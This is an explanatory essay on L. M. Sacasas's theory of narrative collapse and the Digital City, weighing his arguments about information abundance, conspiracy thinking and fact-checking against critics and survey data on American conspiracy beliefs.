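# L. M. Sacasas on narrative collapse and the crisis of the information ecosystem

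## L. M. Sacasas and his way of studying media

L. M. (Michael) Sacasas is an American essayist who writes about technology and its effects on moral and political life. He publishes a newsletter, The Convivial Society, and directs the Christian Study Center of Gainesville, Florida, which runs an educational program for students, faculty and local residents. In essays from 2020, he argued that digital media give people more information than they can fit into any shared story, and he attributed much of the confusion in American public life to this. He called the result narrative collapse, in which people stop believing stories that were once widely accepted, while small competing stories multiply.

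Sacasas's approach comes from media ecology, the study of media as environments that shape perception and social life, whatever content they carry. The phrase dates to a 1967 conversation that included the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan. A media ecologist asks how living with a medium affects people, even when its content is fine. Most public argument about the internet is instead about content, meaning who posted what and whether it was true.

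Sacasas reached the subject through theology. According to his biography at the Christian Study Center, he earned a master's degree in theological studies in 2002 and later became a doctoral candidate at the University of Central Florida, where he studied technology and society with a focus on the political theorist Hannah Arendt. In his first semester there, in late 2009, he started a blog, The Frailest Thing, to think aloud about his reading. He closed it on Thanksgiving Day 2019 with a post mentioning that he had never completed the dissertation. In *The Best of "The Frailest Thing"* (2019), he then announced an e-book of 100 posts from the blog, a little over a tenth of what he had written.

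The sociologist Craig Gay was an early influence on Sacasas. In *Achieving independence for the sake of mutual interdependence*, an interview with the newsletter Connective Tissue, Sacasas recalled reading Gay on why religious people so often fail to live by the beliefs they profess. Gay argued that economic, political and technological structures train people in habits before they reason about anything, whereas a common explanation is that people need better information. In his later writing on politics, Sacasas similarly doubts that better information is a cure, and he is skeptical of fact-checking.

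His main texts on media and public life are these:

- *Nine Theses Regarding the Culture of Digital Media* (The Frailest Thing, 25 November 2019), a page of blunt contrasts between oral, print and digital cultures.
- *The Analog City and the Digital City* (The New Atlantis, Winter 2020), a long essay that began as a keynote lecture at a conference on American democracy and the internet.
- *Narrative Collapse* (The Convivial Society, June 2020), on what happens to stories when people meet information as a searchable mass of separate items.
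- *Resistance Is Futile* (2021) and *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage* (2025), two newsletter essays against the idea that nobody can stop or redirect a new technology. The second concerns AI, to which he returned in 2026.

### What he borrows

McLuhan's line "the medium is the message" has puzzled many readers, but Sacasas thinks McLuhan explained it plainly enough by defining a medium's message as "the change of scale or pace or pattern" that it brings into human affairs. On this definition, one finds the message of the internet by asking how much people now encounter, how fast it reaches them and how it is arranged, not by reading posts. *Narrative Collapse* describes the scale as an unprecedented amount of information about the world, the pace as unrelenting immediacy, and the pattern as a set of new social settings, together with a form closer to a database than to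 a story.

McLuhan added that these effects alter perception and do not operate "at the level of opinions or concepts". That makes the theory interesting but hard to test, since a survey of opinions could miss them.

Sacasas takes a longer history from Walter Ong, a Jesuit scholar of language, whose thesis is the title of his 1986 essay, *Writing Is a Technology That Restructures Thought*. Where nobody can write, knowledge lives only in memory and is lost when the people who hold it die, so they put it into proverbs, rhythm and ritual and guard it conservatively. Writing stores knowledge outside the person, so a society no longer has to work to remember it and is freer to imagine a future unlike its past. Writing also lets people communicate without meeting face to face, but the words must be more exact because they come without gesture or tone. In *Memory, Writing, Alienation* (2011), Sacasas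 listed other things that writing separates, according to Ong: the known from the knower, the past from the present, and logic from rhetoric.

Two of Ong's points are political. Speech between people in the same place tends to be combative (Ong's word was "agonistic"), and writing makes exchanges less so by putting distance between people. Writing also separates administration from the rest of social life, which allows for offices and procedures that do not depend on who is present.

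Electronic media complicate this history. Ong used the term "secondary orality" for a return of speech-like communication among people who can read and who depend on text. The word "secondary" mattered to Sacasas. In late 2016, some commentators on Donald Trump's campaign were suggesting that America was turning back into an oral culture. Sacasas replied in *Orality and Literacy Revisited*, a post on The Frailest Thing, that a society that has known writing cannot unlearn it. He also largely accepted an objection from the critic Alan Jacobs, who pointed out that much of the damage in that election was done with text and blamed platforms that reward novelty and instant response. If Jacobs is right, the design of the platforms explains more than the division between text and speech does.

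Sacasas draws on Neil Postman, the American critic of television, to argue that a new medium changes a whole society. In a passage that appears in *The Postman always rings twice* (2022), Postman wrote that a new medium "does not add something; it changes everything". The printing press made Europe a different Europe, and television changed every campaign, school and church in America. Sacasas applies this to the internet, arguing that fifty years after its invention, America is a different America rather than the old one plus the internet. He also uses Postman's account of how this happens. Technologies change what people think about, what they think with (an argument in a pamphlet differs from a meme), and the community in which thoughts develop. Institutions grow up around a technology and reflect the view of the world it promotes, so they are also in trouble when a newer technology displaces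 it.

Sacasas takes his moral standard from Ivan Illich, the priest and social critic, and Jacques Ellul, the French sociologist. His newsletter's title is a tribute to Illich's *Tools for Conviviality* and a response to Ellul's *The Technological Society*, a severe critique of how modern technology orders life. Sacasas takes from Illich the idea that tools and institutions which grow past a human scale stop making people more capable and start making them dependent. His own example is satellite navigation, which gets drivers across town but leaves them unable to find the way without it.

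### The two cities

In *The City of God*, Augustine divided humanity into two cities, the faithful and the faithless. Their citizens used the same roads, traded in the same markets and served in the same army, but had different loves and loyalties. As the faithful grew in number, the public realm they shared with everyone else changed in character.

*The Analog City and the Digital City* keeps this structure and drops the theology. The Analog City stands for the political habits that print and broadcasting formed, and the Digital City for those that the internet forms. People with different habits share one public sphere and baffle each other. One person can have both sets of habits, as Sacasas says he does, but he notes that a growing number of people have known only the Digital City. He explains that the conflict surfaced so late because, although the web was about thirty years old in 2020,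 smartphones had made it a constant presence only during the previous decade.

In Sacasas's account, print led citizens to trust argument. Reading and writing are slow, which encouraged the belief that anyone trained to think would eventually reject false ideas. Printed words also lack the force of a voice in the room, so letting people publish nearly anything seemed fairly harmless. Broadcasting does not fit this account well. Sacasas says that radio and television, which reached a scattered mass audience at once, helped replace slow reflection with instant reaction, and that television does not encourage sustained argument. Most of the Analog City's virtues therefore belong to print, and broadcasting must have been weakening them for decades before the web arrived. Sacasas does say that the Analog City inherited from both, but because his analogy has only two cities, it attributes to the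 internet some changes that television had begun.

Words regain some of the force of speech online. Sacasas illustrates this force with the biblical story of Isaac, who cannot take back the blessing that Jacob tricked him into giving, because in that world a spoken word is an action. Posts also act on people, and the harm is hard to contain. He argues that citizens who experience words this way will want filters and moderators more than unlimited free speech.

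He then follows the change through four kinds of experience, starting with the self. The philosopher Charles Taylor contrasted the "porous" self of an enchanted world, open to spirits and curses, with the "buffered" self of modernity, which feels sealed off and in charge of its own meanings. Sacasas thinks the internet makes people porous again, with algorithms in place of spirits. People may be denied credit, a job interview or welfare by systems they can neither inspect nor appeal against. In Taylor's enchanted world, vulnerable people sheltered in a community and feared the heretic who might compromise its purity. Sacasas expects that citizens of the Digital City will likewise seek refuge in a group and strive to keep it pure. The vulnerability he describes is real, but in the essay he bases his prediction of purity politics only on the parallel with Taylor.

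People online know that they are managing the impression they make, and they suspect that everyone else is doing the same. This more everyday pressure on the self would seem to me the better argument if it had more evidence behind it.

An appeal to the common good then looks like one more performance, and Sacasas says that taking it at face value requires "a great leap of faith".

People's sense of time narrows to the present. They document their lives more thoroughly than ever, but the feed carries each entry out of sight almost as a spoken word fades, and an automatic "on this day" reminder brings back a fragment without its context. Place also matters less. Modern nations define citizenship by territory, whereas online communities form among people who share a moment and may live anywhere. Sacasas expects shifting digital attachments to replace loyalty to the nation, though he does not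 expect the state itself to disappear soon.

The last change concerns institutions. Courts, universities, the press, science and the market all drew authority from a belief that they were neutral and served everyone. The internet multiplies narrow identities and brings them together in forums where nobody has a sense of a larger whole. Sacasas argues that under those conditions people stop believing in neutrality and come to see compromise as naive or as a trick of the elite.

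### The charge of technological determinism

Critics have long accused media ecologists of treating history as a product of technology. In *media beyond mcluhan*, the media scholar Mack Hagood says the most frequent criticism of McLuhan is that his theory ignores the social, political and economic forces at work alongside the technology. Potts (2008) describes an extensive literature, much of it on the political left, that argues instead for the "social shaping of technology". Potts adds that digital networks have given scholars a reason to reconsider the older view. At least one media ecology enthusiast accepts the criticism, in a post titled *Yes, Media Ecology is Technologically Deterministic*.

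Technological determinism can mean that technology develops along a course nobody can alter, or that a technology, once in use, determines how a society thinks and organises itself. Sacasas has argued against the first claim for most of his career. In 2012 he named it the "Borg Complex", after the *Star Trek* aliens who announce that resistance is futile. In *Resistance Is Futile* he recalls a technology executive who predicted that within three years going without Google's computerised glasses would seem "barbaric"; the glasses failed to catch on. He allows for what the historian Thomas Hughes called technological momentum, in which a system is flexible early on and grows harder to change as infrastructure builds up around it.

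None of that rebuts the second claim, which could undermine the two-cities essay. A person can believe both that societies choose their media freely and that the chosen medium determines the politics that follow.

Sacasas anticipates the charge of determinism near the start of the essay, where he warns against "crassly deterministic just-so stories" and denies that digital media will change American politics regardless of ideology, economics or existing culture. He says he is describing a shift in the ground on which those forces play out. This position is defensible, because media can make some political changes easier and others harder without determining which ones happen. The essay is also worded more carefully in places than the *Nine Theses*, where Sacasas declared that all information "is now disinformation" rather than "potentially" so, as he writes in the essay.

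But he does not always keep to this limit. Right after the disclaimer, he writes that nobody can radically transform a society's communications without radically altering its culture. This is compatible with the reply because it leaves the direction of change open, but the middle of the essay specifies a direction. There he writes that the abundance of information "renders implausible" the ideal of the well-informed citizen, and that the Digital City "disabuses" its inhabitants of their belief in neutral institutions. Ideology and economics play almost no part in his explanation here, although he had promised in the disclaimer to take them into account.

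Sacasas denies that trust in the neutrality of institutions has fallen because arguments against the liberal order won. To think so, he writes, would be to assume that the Analog City still rules. This treats a rival explanation as a symptom of old-fashioned habits. People may have stopped trusting certain institutions because those institutions failed them, or because critics made a good case. The essay offers no evidence against either possibility, although Sacasas says that the new media are only "in part" the cause.

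Sacasas is cautious again in the final pages, where he writes that digital media "appears" to tend toward fragmentation, that things may get worse before they get better, and that the loss of old illusions might even leave people more responsible. The claims in between are best read as hypotheses about what digital media tend to encourage. A natural way to test them would be to compare countries that have the same phones and platforms but different parties, broadcasters and levels of trust. Sacasas writes almost entirely about the United States and does not make that comparison.

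## Why digital media weaken shared stories

*Narrative Collapse*, a newsletter essay of 14 June 2020, is Sacasas's fullest account of how abundant information weakens shared belief. It appeared in the first months of the pandemic, as protests filled American streets. He wrote that people had lived through worse, but never with so many rival explanations that settled so little.

His argument has four steps:

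1. People make sense of events by telling stories about them.
2. A story works by selecting some events, connecting them and leaving out the rest.
3. Online, people meet a loose collection of separate items, and they can see that someone could connect these in many different ways.
4. Any story they then come across looks like one more item in the collection, so it loses the authority to organize the others.

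Sacasas thinks the digital media environment as a whole, which he calls the Database, is making people lose the habit of deferring to authoritative, comprehensive stories that many of them share. He calls this habit Narrative with a capital N. Particular stories, which he calls narratives with a small n, are still multiplying.

### Stories as a tool

Sacasas calls narrative a technology. He extends the word to techniques with no material form, as people already do when they call an algorithm a technology. The idea comes from the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, who in *Narrative and Database* (2007) called narrative "an essential technology for human beings" because its main purpose is to search for meaning.

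Sacasas thinks people need a story to answer the question "Who are you?", though a list of facts may be enough to answer "What are you?" He cites the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who wrote in *After Virtue* that people can work out what to do only once they know which stories they belong to. People learn what to value and whom to imitate from stories about a family, a nation or a faith. They also use these stories as a filter, fitting each new event into the ones they already hold. Sacasas does not regret this filtering and cannot see how it could be otherwise.

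Some scholars think claims like these go too far. The Stanford Humanities Center's *What's Wrong With Narrative?* accepts that narrative is valuable and often indispensable, but argues that it has spread into areas where it doesn't belong. The piece also mentions the philosopher Galen Strawson, who thinks many people have no use for a story of their own lives. Strawson's view counts against what Sacasas says about identity, but less against the rest of Sacasas's argument, which needs only the weaker claim that people use stories to understand public events.

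A narrative has to leave things out to be useful. Someone describing their day, for example, omits nearly all of it. Sacasas therefore calls narratives "instruments of forgetting". A database, by contrast, is meant to keep everything and let people find it again.

### One path or many

The contrast between stories and databases goes back to the media theorist Lev Manovich, whose *Database as a Symbolic Form* (1998) explains it with a distinction from linguistics. The words of a written sentence appear in order on the page, while the words the writer might have used instead exist only in the minds of writer and reader. Similarly, other people see the skirt and jacket someone is wearing and can only imagine the ones left in the wardrobe. A novel or a film also shows the chosen sequence without the alternatives.

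A database reverses this. The alternatives are all visible, and a sequence exists only when someone picks a route through them. Hayles endorsed this part of Manovich's account, and Sacasas quotes it from Hayles's essay. He concludes that a person reading a book follows a path an author has marked out, whereas a person online sees the whole field and knows that other paths cross it.

Sacasas follows Manovich in using "database" for anything that users experience as a collection of items to view, navigate and search, whether or not it looks like a table of data. In his example, people cut an online film into clips, single lines and animated images, which circulate separately from the whole. Someone may know a scene well as a joke without knowing what happens before or after it. The director's sequence still exists, but it is now only one of the ways people come across the material.

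A made-up example, not from Sacasas's essay, shows how quickly the number of possible stories grows as reports accumulate. If ten reports of an event are circulating and a story consists of any four of them in some order, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possible stories. With twenty reports, there are 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 = 116,280, about 23 times as many. If storytellers must keep to the order in which things happened, the totals drop to 210 and 4,845, but the ratio stays the same.

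These numbers are counts of possible stories, not of stories that anyone believes. Most of the sequences would be nonsense. Manovich warned that opening records in an arbitrary order does not make a narrative, because a narrative needs connected events that actors cause or experience. A whole country could also settle on one sequence and ignore the other 116,279. The example more reliably shows how much each story omits. A storyteller who uses four reports leaves out six if there are ten and sixteen if there are twenty, and a critic can ask about every one of them.

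Sacasas followed the essay with an addendum and later restated its argument more briefly in The Convivial Society's *Dots Will Be Connected*. He wrote that piece in February 2023, after the American military had shot down a Chinese balloon and a train carrying chemicals had derailed in Ohio. In it he put more weight on timing. He argued that people now see videos, claims and images of an event before any source with broad authority has explained it. This version is narrower and easier to test, since a researcher could measure the delay. It applies best to sudden events, because a census or a long trial gives the authorities time to speak first.

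### What he expects to follow

*Narrative Collapse* ends with fifteen consequences, which Sacasas offers as "analytic gambits" to start a discussion. Several are about endings. A story has to end somewhere, and where it ends affects what the earlier events mean. Online, new material keeps arriving, so every account remains open to revision. The demand for instant explanation makes this worse. Officials and journalists who explain an event immediately have to keep updating what they said, and anyone can use their earlier versions, which stay on the record, to cast doubt on the current one. This is the most convincing item on the list because people can watch it happen.

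Sacasas also writes that the Database is "indifferent to truth", meaning that it can hold both true and false items, and their form doesn't show which to trust. An official account becomes just another entry. Platforms add warning labels and fact-checks, but he thinks these efforts are mostly futile.

His remarks about time depend on the difference between order and development. A database can sort entries by date, but it doesn't show how a later event changes the meaning of an earlier one. Suppose a woman posted something cruel at nineteen and apologized for it at thirty. In a biography, the apology would change what readers made of the earlier post. A search returns both with their dates but doesn't relate them. Sacasas concludes that redemption makes sense only within a story. Without one, people who want to control how others see their past can only delete entries, because a single forgotten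 entry could upset the account they give of themselves.

Sacasas says that persuasion comes down to repetition. His reasoning seems to be that when no entry has more standing than another, people will believe the one they see most often. He gives no evidence for this, and it fits badly with his claim that every entry carries equal weight, because anyone who can pay for repetition or automate it can give some entries much more weight than others.

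Sacasas argues that without a Narrative to rely on, people have to improvise stories about the world and themselves, and they guard these jealously because their identity depends on them. Some will want to impose order by any means. He thinks the people in the worst position are those who still believe they can produce a story that brings everyone together. He also admits that stories may be too simple for problems on the present scale, yet people may need them to act responsibly, and he does not resolve this difficulty.

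### Feeds are not open databases

The argument is weakest in its description of life online. Very few people browse an unsorted archive. They look at a feed or a page of search results that a company's software has already ranked, and a chatbot that gives a single answer hides the alternatives even more. In a note to the essay, Sacasas concedes that people usually encounter an interface and not the database behind it, and that algorithms limit their independence. He replies that using the internet still feels more like "navigating across the open sea than driving along a paved road".

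People may navigate digital media when they search, but when they scroll, they choose little beyond when to stop. The Metropolitan Review's *Stop the Stream*, an essay on narrative collapse, argues that platforms want people to keep moving rather than dwell on one post for long.

Sacasas's conclusion could still hold despite this correction, but for a different reason from the one he gives. A ranked feed puts items in a sequence, but nobody has connected them. A war report, a recipe and a friend's holiday follow one another because software predicted that each would hold the user's attention. Like the arbitrary run of records Manovich describes, this sequence is not a narrative. Feeds might therefore weaken shared stories even among users who never think about the paths they did not take.

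Items online also seem equal for reasons that Sacasas does not discuss. The newsletter Things That Caught My Attention points out that Facebook designed its feed so that items from different sources would look much the same. A uniform feed was clean and easy to use, kept attention on Facebook, and was technically simpler than showing each newspaper in its own style. If so, readers lost the visible differences between careful and careless newspapers at least partly because of a company's decision, which the company could reverse.

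### Enemies or partners

Manovich called narrative and database "natural enemies" because each makes meaning from the world in its own way. Sacasas repeats the phrase, although he relies on an essay that Hayles wrote to reject that view. Hayles calls the two "natural symbionts", like a water buffalo and the bird that eats the insects on its back. A database can show that Walt Whitman used one word 298 times in *Leaves of Grass* and another only three times, but someone has to interpret the difference, and interpretation nearly always brings in a story.

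Hayles also thinks that data can strengthen stories. People in ancient Greece and Rome accepted a story as an adequate explanation of how the world began or why the wind blows. People now expect data when they want to know whether the climate is warming or a recession is coming, so a story that fits the data has more authority. Hayles gives the example of Alan Greenspan, who turned the figures into a story when he testified before Congress as chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. It was the story that spread through the news. Sacasas leaves out this possibility. He treats more information as a threat to every authoritative story, but it can also help people reject bad stories and give them grounds for trusting one that the data support.

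Hayles nevertheless agrees with him on the central point. As data accumulate, so do the ways of interpreting them, and "no one narrative is likely to dominate". This is because someone can add a row to a database without disturbing the others, but adding an event to a story usually changes the whole story. Hayles cites Harry Mathews's novel *The Journalist*, whose narrator tries to list everything that happens to him and keeps thinking of more items until the list becomes unworkable and he breaks down. But Hayles does not regard the end of a single dominant story as a disaster, because the growth of data also keeps producing new stories.

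Databases are selective too, because somebody decides what to collect and which categories to use, and whatever does not fit is left blank or left out. *Narrative, Database, and Archive* argues that these decisions necessarily involve narrative structures, which makes database and narrative hard to separate. Manovich was wary of tying either form to a technology. He noted that the ancient Greeks had both epics and encyclopedias, and that printed books suit novels and photograph albums equally well. He expected digital media to change the balance between the two forms without replacing one with the other.

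### Records that keep their authority

The fourth step, from seeing alternatives to losing authority, needs more support than Sacasas gives it. Jurors hear two lawyers build opposite stories from the same evidence, and their verdict still has authority. In a *Reading memo*, Ben Jarman applied Sacasas's essay to a related case, that of people serving long prison sentences.

Prisons are largely offline, but they rely on records, and Jarman finds that much of the essay fits them well. A prisoner convicted of murder may sincerely say that he has changed, but staff can always read his conduct differently, and the original offense is always in the file. In risk assessments, past violence raises the statistical likelihood of future violence, and the calculation stays the same even if the man has become less dangerous. As Sacasas would predict, the record leaves no room for redemption, which only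 human judgment can provide.

Sacasas expects an official account to lose its authority and become one entry among many. In prison, however, the official account prevails because the institution has far more power than its prisoners. Those who want some of their liberties back must describe themselves in terms that the assessors will accept, which is painful and dishonoring for anyone whose own story differs from the official one. Jarman suggests that the crisis of authority online is partly a shift in the balance of power between people who claim the right to tell a story.

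A prisoner may reject the official account and still have to live by it. Sacasas is mainly concerned with belief, so the prison case does not refute him, but it suggests that the form in which people encounter information cannot fully explain why shared stories weaken. An official story may lose influence online partly because nobody there has to act on it.

### Was there ever a shared story?

In *Truth in a Digital Media Ecosystem*, a shorter version of his argument published by AI and Faith, Sacasas compares two kinds of public event. Americans of the right age can say where they were when John F. Kennedy was shot, when the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded and when planes hit the World Trade Center, and they tend to remember the same few images. But many people saw hundreds of clips and comments about the storming of the Capitol on 6 January 2021 before they heard any coherent account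 of it.

The comparison conflates shared memory with shared explanation. Broadcasting gave Americans a shared memory of Kennedy's death, but not a shared explanation of it. In the 2023 essay, Sacasas himself uses Kevin Costner in the film *JFK* as shorthand for a conspiracy theorist. The Common Reader's *Village Gossip, Daily Paper, Metaverse* (2022), which draws on Sacasas, describes the age of mass media as a "brief time of illusory consensus". On that view, Sacasas is comparing the present with a few unusual decades in which a small number of broadcasters made agreement look wider than it was.

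The phrase "narrative collapse" is older than Sacasas's essay. The American media critic Douglas Rushkoff used it in his 2013 book *Present Shock*, where he traced the collapse back to television. According to The Metropolitan Review, Rushkoff thought that remote controls and video games changed viewers in the 1980s by letting them leave a story whenever it bored them. By the 1990s, *Beavis and Butt-Head* centered on two teenagers who watched music videos and mocked them. Rushkoff also blamed storytellers, saying their incompetence and manipulation had taught young viewers to protect themselves. His explanation differs from Sacasas's because it implies that storytellers partly deserved to lose their authority.

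In a 2024 conversation with the comedian Brendon Lemon, Rushkoff said that stories once let people know what success would look like and how far away it was, as when Kennedy promised a moon landing or Martin Luther King Jr. spoke of a dream. Without such stories, he said, people connect scattered dots into their own patterns. He was less sure than Sacasas that the old stories deserved their place, and wondered whether narrative had ever been more than a comfort against despair.

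Television's later history complicates both accounts. The Metropolitan Review's essay says DVDs made series such as *The Sopranos* and *The Wire* easier to follow, because viewers could replay episodes they had forgotten and watch without channel-hopping. A DVD is a digital archive that people can enter at any point, yet here it helped them follow longer and more complicated stories.

In *The Crisis of Narration*, the philosopher Byung-Chul Han (2024) argues that storytelling once bound communities together but has become "storyselling", a marketing technique. *Phono Sapiens*, a sympathetic review in *First Things*, explains that Han contrasts narrative with information. The Greek historian Herodotus could leave an event unexplained because his audience knew what the sack of a city meant, whereas charts and viral clips keep people alert without leading to any conclusion. Han and Sacasas both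 think that small stories can multiply even as large ones are lost. But Sacasas thinks people still tell stories as readily as ever and cannot get others to defer to them. Han thinks people are losing the ability to narrate at all, and he blames capitalism as well as technology.

American Affairs' *The Business—and Politics—of Storytelling* (2024) is much less sympathetic to Han. It observes that he relies heavily on a 1930s essay about the storyteller by the German critic Walter Benjamin. If storytelling was already in decline then, the internet cannot have started the decline. The review also denies that large political stories have stopped working. Donald Trump's first campaign told a story about American economic decline that organized many voters' daily experience and let them imagine a way out.

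Smaller groups also have strong stories. In *Deep Lore, Digital Witch Hunts, and the Battle For Shared Reality*, Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, describes how internet communities build mythologies so elaborate that a single phrase can recall a whole plot to members and mean nothing to outsiders. Followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory do not seem to treat their story as one entry among many.

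Sacasas could answer that neither example is a Narrative in his sense, because millions of other Americans reject each story. But he never says how many people have to accept a story before it counts. If nearly everyone must, America may not have had many Narratives when it had three television networks either. If half a country is enough, Trump's supporters had one in 2016, while using the same phones and platforms as everyone else.

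## From too much information to conspiracy thinking and polarization

A few months before *Narrative Collapse*, Sacasas described what people do when they have more information than they can judge and nobody they trust to judge it for them. The Convivial Society's *We're All Conspiracy Theorists Now* is a short newsletter essay from early 2020, when the coronavirus was a new story and theories about it were already circulating on Twitter. He offers the title as a provocation, with this argument behind it:

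1. People meet far more claims than they have time to check, even if they limit themselves to the sane and serious ones.
2. They therefore have to trust others in order to know anything, and the more there is to know, the more they have to trust.
3. The institutions they used to trust have failed them.
4. They still want to make sense of events, and the internet holds material for almost any pattern.
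5. When they connect the facts for themselves, the result looks like conspiracy theorizing, and may feel like it too.

Sacasas's example is a rumor that a baseball player had worn a hidden buzzer that told him which pitch was coming. Within minutes, he writes, everyone became an amateur investigator. The rumor was not absurd, since Major League Baseball had just punished the Houston Astros for using a camera to steal opponents' signs, and fans were extending that real conspiracy. They studied the footage much as a reporter would, but they could not question the player or search the clubhouse, so they had to either trust somebody who could or keep guessing.

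Sacasas suspects the trouble goes back to Immanuel Kant's advice to think for oneself and reject authority. Kant could spend his days on intellectual work and had much less to read. Most people today have neither advantage, yet democracies expect them to be informed citizens.

He thinks the result is exhaustion, which pulls people toward two extremes. One is "epistemic nihilism", or giving up on finding out what is true. The other is a sectarianism that could turn violent, in which people accept whatever their own side believes. He expects most people to end up somewhere between the two. He treats polarization and group loyalty as defenses, which the design of social media makes worse. A group sorts claims for its members, so they have fewer to judge themselves. Apathy and irony are defenses too, since people who have stopped caring don't need to decide what is true.

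The first two steps are hard to dispute. The idea of defenses is hard to test, because joining a side, ignoring politics and joking about it all count as confirmation. It needs evidence about who reacts in each way and when.

### Why more facts might not help

In his two-cities essay in The New Atlantis, Sacasas describes three levels of information and their effects on belief. When information is scarce, people tend to be credulous, because someone who knows few facts is easy to persuade. When it is abundant, as it already was in early modern societies, they become skeptical, because the truth seems harder to pin down as the amount there is to know grows. When it is superabundant, a condition the media scholar Jay David Bolter calls "digital plenitude", people can find facts to support any view and start to feel that truth isn't real.

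The last step is a big one. Someone who reads contradictory reviews of a kettle concludes that some of the reviewers are wrong, not that the kettle has no properties. Sacasas says superabundance "encourages" the stronger conclusion, but doesn't say how many people draw it.

He applies the idea to fact-checking, which many commentators wanted more of after the 2016 election. He writes that part of him approved, part of him could not believe that anyone thought it would be enough, and part of him just shrugged. If people already have too much to evaluate, a fact-check adds one more thing. It also relies on the trust that is missing, because a reader who distrusts a newspaper will probably distrust its fact-checkers. He concludes that fact-checking may "in some cases" make matters worse.

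Researchers have tested one version of this idea. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a "backfire effect", in which some conservatives who read a correction believed more firmly that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants, and reported in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) that they could not produce the effect. Their results suggest that corrections do not usually harden false beliefs.

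Sacasas's broader worry, though, is that people might accept each correction and still come away from hundreds of them less confident that anything they read is true. To test that, researchers would have to show some people fact-checks regularly for months and then measure their trust in accurate reports as well as false ones. If trust in the accurate reports did not fall, he would be wrong about fact-checking.

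His own earlier advice was more practical. In "The Ethics of Information Literacy", a late 2016 post on The Frailest Thing, he suggested that students ask three questions about anything they read:

1. Who wrote this?
2. Why should I trust them?
3. Do I want this to be true?

The second question is about trust, because no reader can be an expert in every field. The third is about the reader. Someone who wants a claim to be true should try to doubt it, and someone who wants it to be false should try to argue for it. A reader who doesn't care risks believing the first thing that comes along. Sacasas therefore saw information literacy as partly a moral education, in which students learn to care more about the truth than about being right.

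Librarians have run into the same limits. Fister recalls in *reimagining information literacy in the QAnon era* that they built tens of thousands of fact-checking guides, and thinks this work did little to address the underlying problem.

The 2016 advice fits poorly with the 2020 essays. Asking "Why should I trust them?" is of little use to readers who no longer trust anyone. Asking "Do I want this to be true?" is more useful because it needs no outside authority, but nobody can ask it about every post in a feed.

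### Conspiracy beliefs over time

*Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?* (Uscinski, Enders and colleagues, 2022) found no overall increase among Americans. The researchers took 37 questions about conspiracy theories from national polls conducted between 1966 and 2020 and asked Americans them again in the same words. Belief had risen significantly on six, fallen on fifteen and stayed about the same on sixteen, and the average change was a drop of nearly four percentage points. Most Americans would nevertheless agree with Sacasas's title. In polls the researchers cite, 73% said that conspiracy theories were "out of control", and about 77% blamed social media and the internet for an increase.

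Ten of the questions date from before 2000, when most Americans were not yet online:

| Belief | First poll | May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| More than one person was involved in killing John F. Kennedy | 50% (1966) | 56% |
| The government faked the moon landings | 6% (1995) | 10% |
| The government is hiding evidence of UFOs or alien visits | 49% (1996) | 50% |
| AIDS is a way of destroying minorities | 16% (1995) | 15% |
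| A larger conspiracy killed Robert Kennedy | 48% (1981) | 43% |
| Roosevelt knew of the plan to bomb Pearl Harbor and let it happen | 31% (1991) | 19% |
| Police conspired to frame O. J. Simpson | 34% (1995) | 11% |
| A larger conspiracy killed Martin Luther King Jr. | 59% (1981) | 33% |
| There is a national conspiracy to kill police | 44% (1970) | 16% |
| Reagan's campaign made a deal with Iran to delay the release of hostages | 43% (1991) | 12% |

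Some of these declines may only mean that people forgot old scandals. But if more popular theories were replacing the old ones, the theories that pollsters asked about more recently should have started out with more support. Uscinski and colleagues found that they started out with less. Even during the pandemic, the share of Americans who thought powerful people had deliberately created and released the coronavirus went from 31% in March 2020 to 29% in May 2021. In six European countries, the team compared answers from 2016 and 2018 in 35 cases, and belief rose in one and fell in seven.

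Sacasas mentions overhearing strangers in a restaurant say that Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who died in jail in 2019, had not killed himself. He took it as a sign of how common the conspiratorial style had become. He was right that it was common, since half of Americans agreed in March 2020 that someone had murdered Epstein to cover up his network's crimes, and 48% did a year later.

The team also measured a general tendency to see conspiracies. In eight surveys from 2012 to 2021, it asked Americans how far they agreed with four statements, such as that plots "hatched in secret places" control much of their lives. Average agreement rose by 0.17 points on a five-point scale between 2012 and 2016, but by 2018 it had fallen below its 2012 level. Sacasas says the internet became a constant presence in roughly this decade, so if he were predicting a steady rise, it should have appeared in these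 surveys. Polls may miss some conspiracy thinking, since the most suspicious people may refuse to take part.

The older polls also suggest that Americans distrusted official accounts long before the web. In 1966, half doubted the official account of Kennedy's murder. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, the share who trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time fell from about three quarters in 1964 to little more than a third in 1974, after Vietnam and Watergate. Digital media can't have caused that decline. They may have kept trust from recovering, or spread distrust to other institutions, but that is a weaker claim than the third step of his argument suggests.

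It is also hard to tell whether insecurity and distrust lead to conspiracy beliefs or follow from them. In *Longitudinal analysis shows possible distinct patterns of associations between conspiracy beliefs*, Adamus, Šrol and colleagues (2025) surveyed the same 925 people three times. One of their statistical models suggested that a sense of financial insecurity followed conspiracy beliefs, although one might expect the reverse. People might also lose trust in institutions because of a conspiracy theory they already believe.

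### A style of reasoning

Sacasas could reply that he said ordinary attempts to understand events now resemble conspiracy theories, not that more people believe them. Someone can spend an evening comparing clips, suspect a cover-up and go to bed undecided, and a survey of beliefs will not record that. The four statements from 2012 to 2021 don't capture it either, because they are about whether secret groups run the world, not how people put evidence together.

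This is a fair defense, but the resemblance is only partial. Commonweal describes a conspiracist as someone who connects events that have no apparent connection and then treats every new piece of evidence, or the lack of any, as further proof. A baseball fan who would drop the buzzer theory after a convincing denial doesn't fit that description. This difference matters more than their shared use of slow-motion video, and the slogan that everyone is a conspiracy theorist obscures it. The conspiracist style is also not new. The historian Richard Hofstadter traced its modern form to fears about the Illuminati, a Bavarian secret society founded in 1776.

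Other writers think the newest conspiracy talk does very little to connect the dots. Aspen Institute's *Free Speech and Religion* (2020) summarizes the view of the political scientists Russell Muirhead and Nancy Rosenblum, who call it conspiracy without the theory. The philosopher Rachel Fraser similarly writes that conspiracy theorists used to imitate research, whereas their successors simply assert something, such as that an election was rigged, and when asked for evidence, answer that a lot of people are saying it. People who talk like this don't need a vast archive, so the fourth step of Sacasas's argument doesn't explain them.

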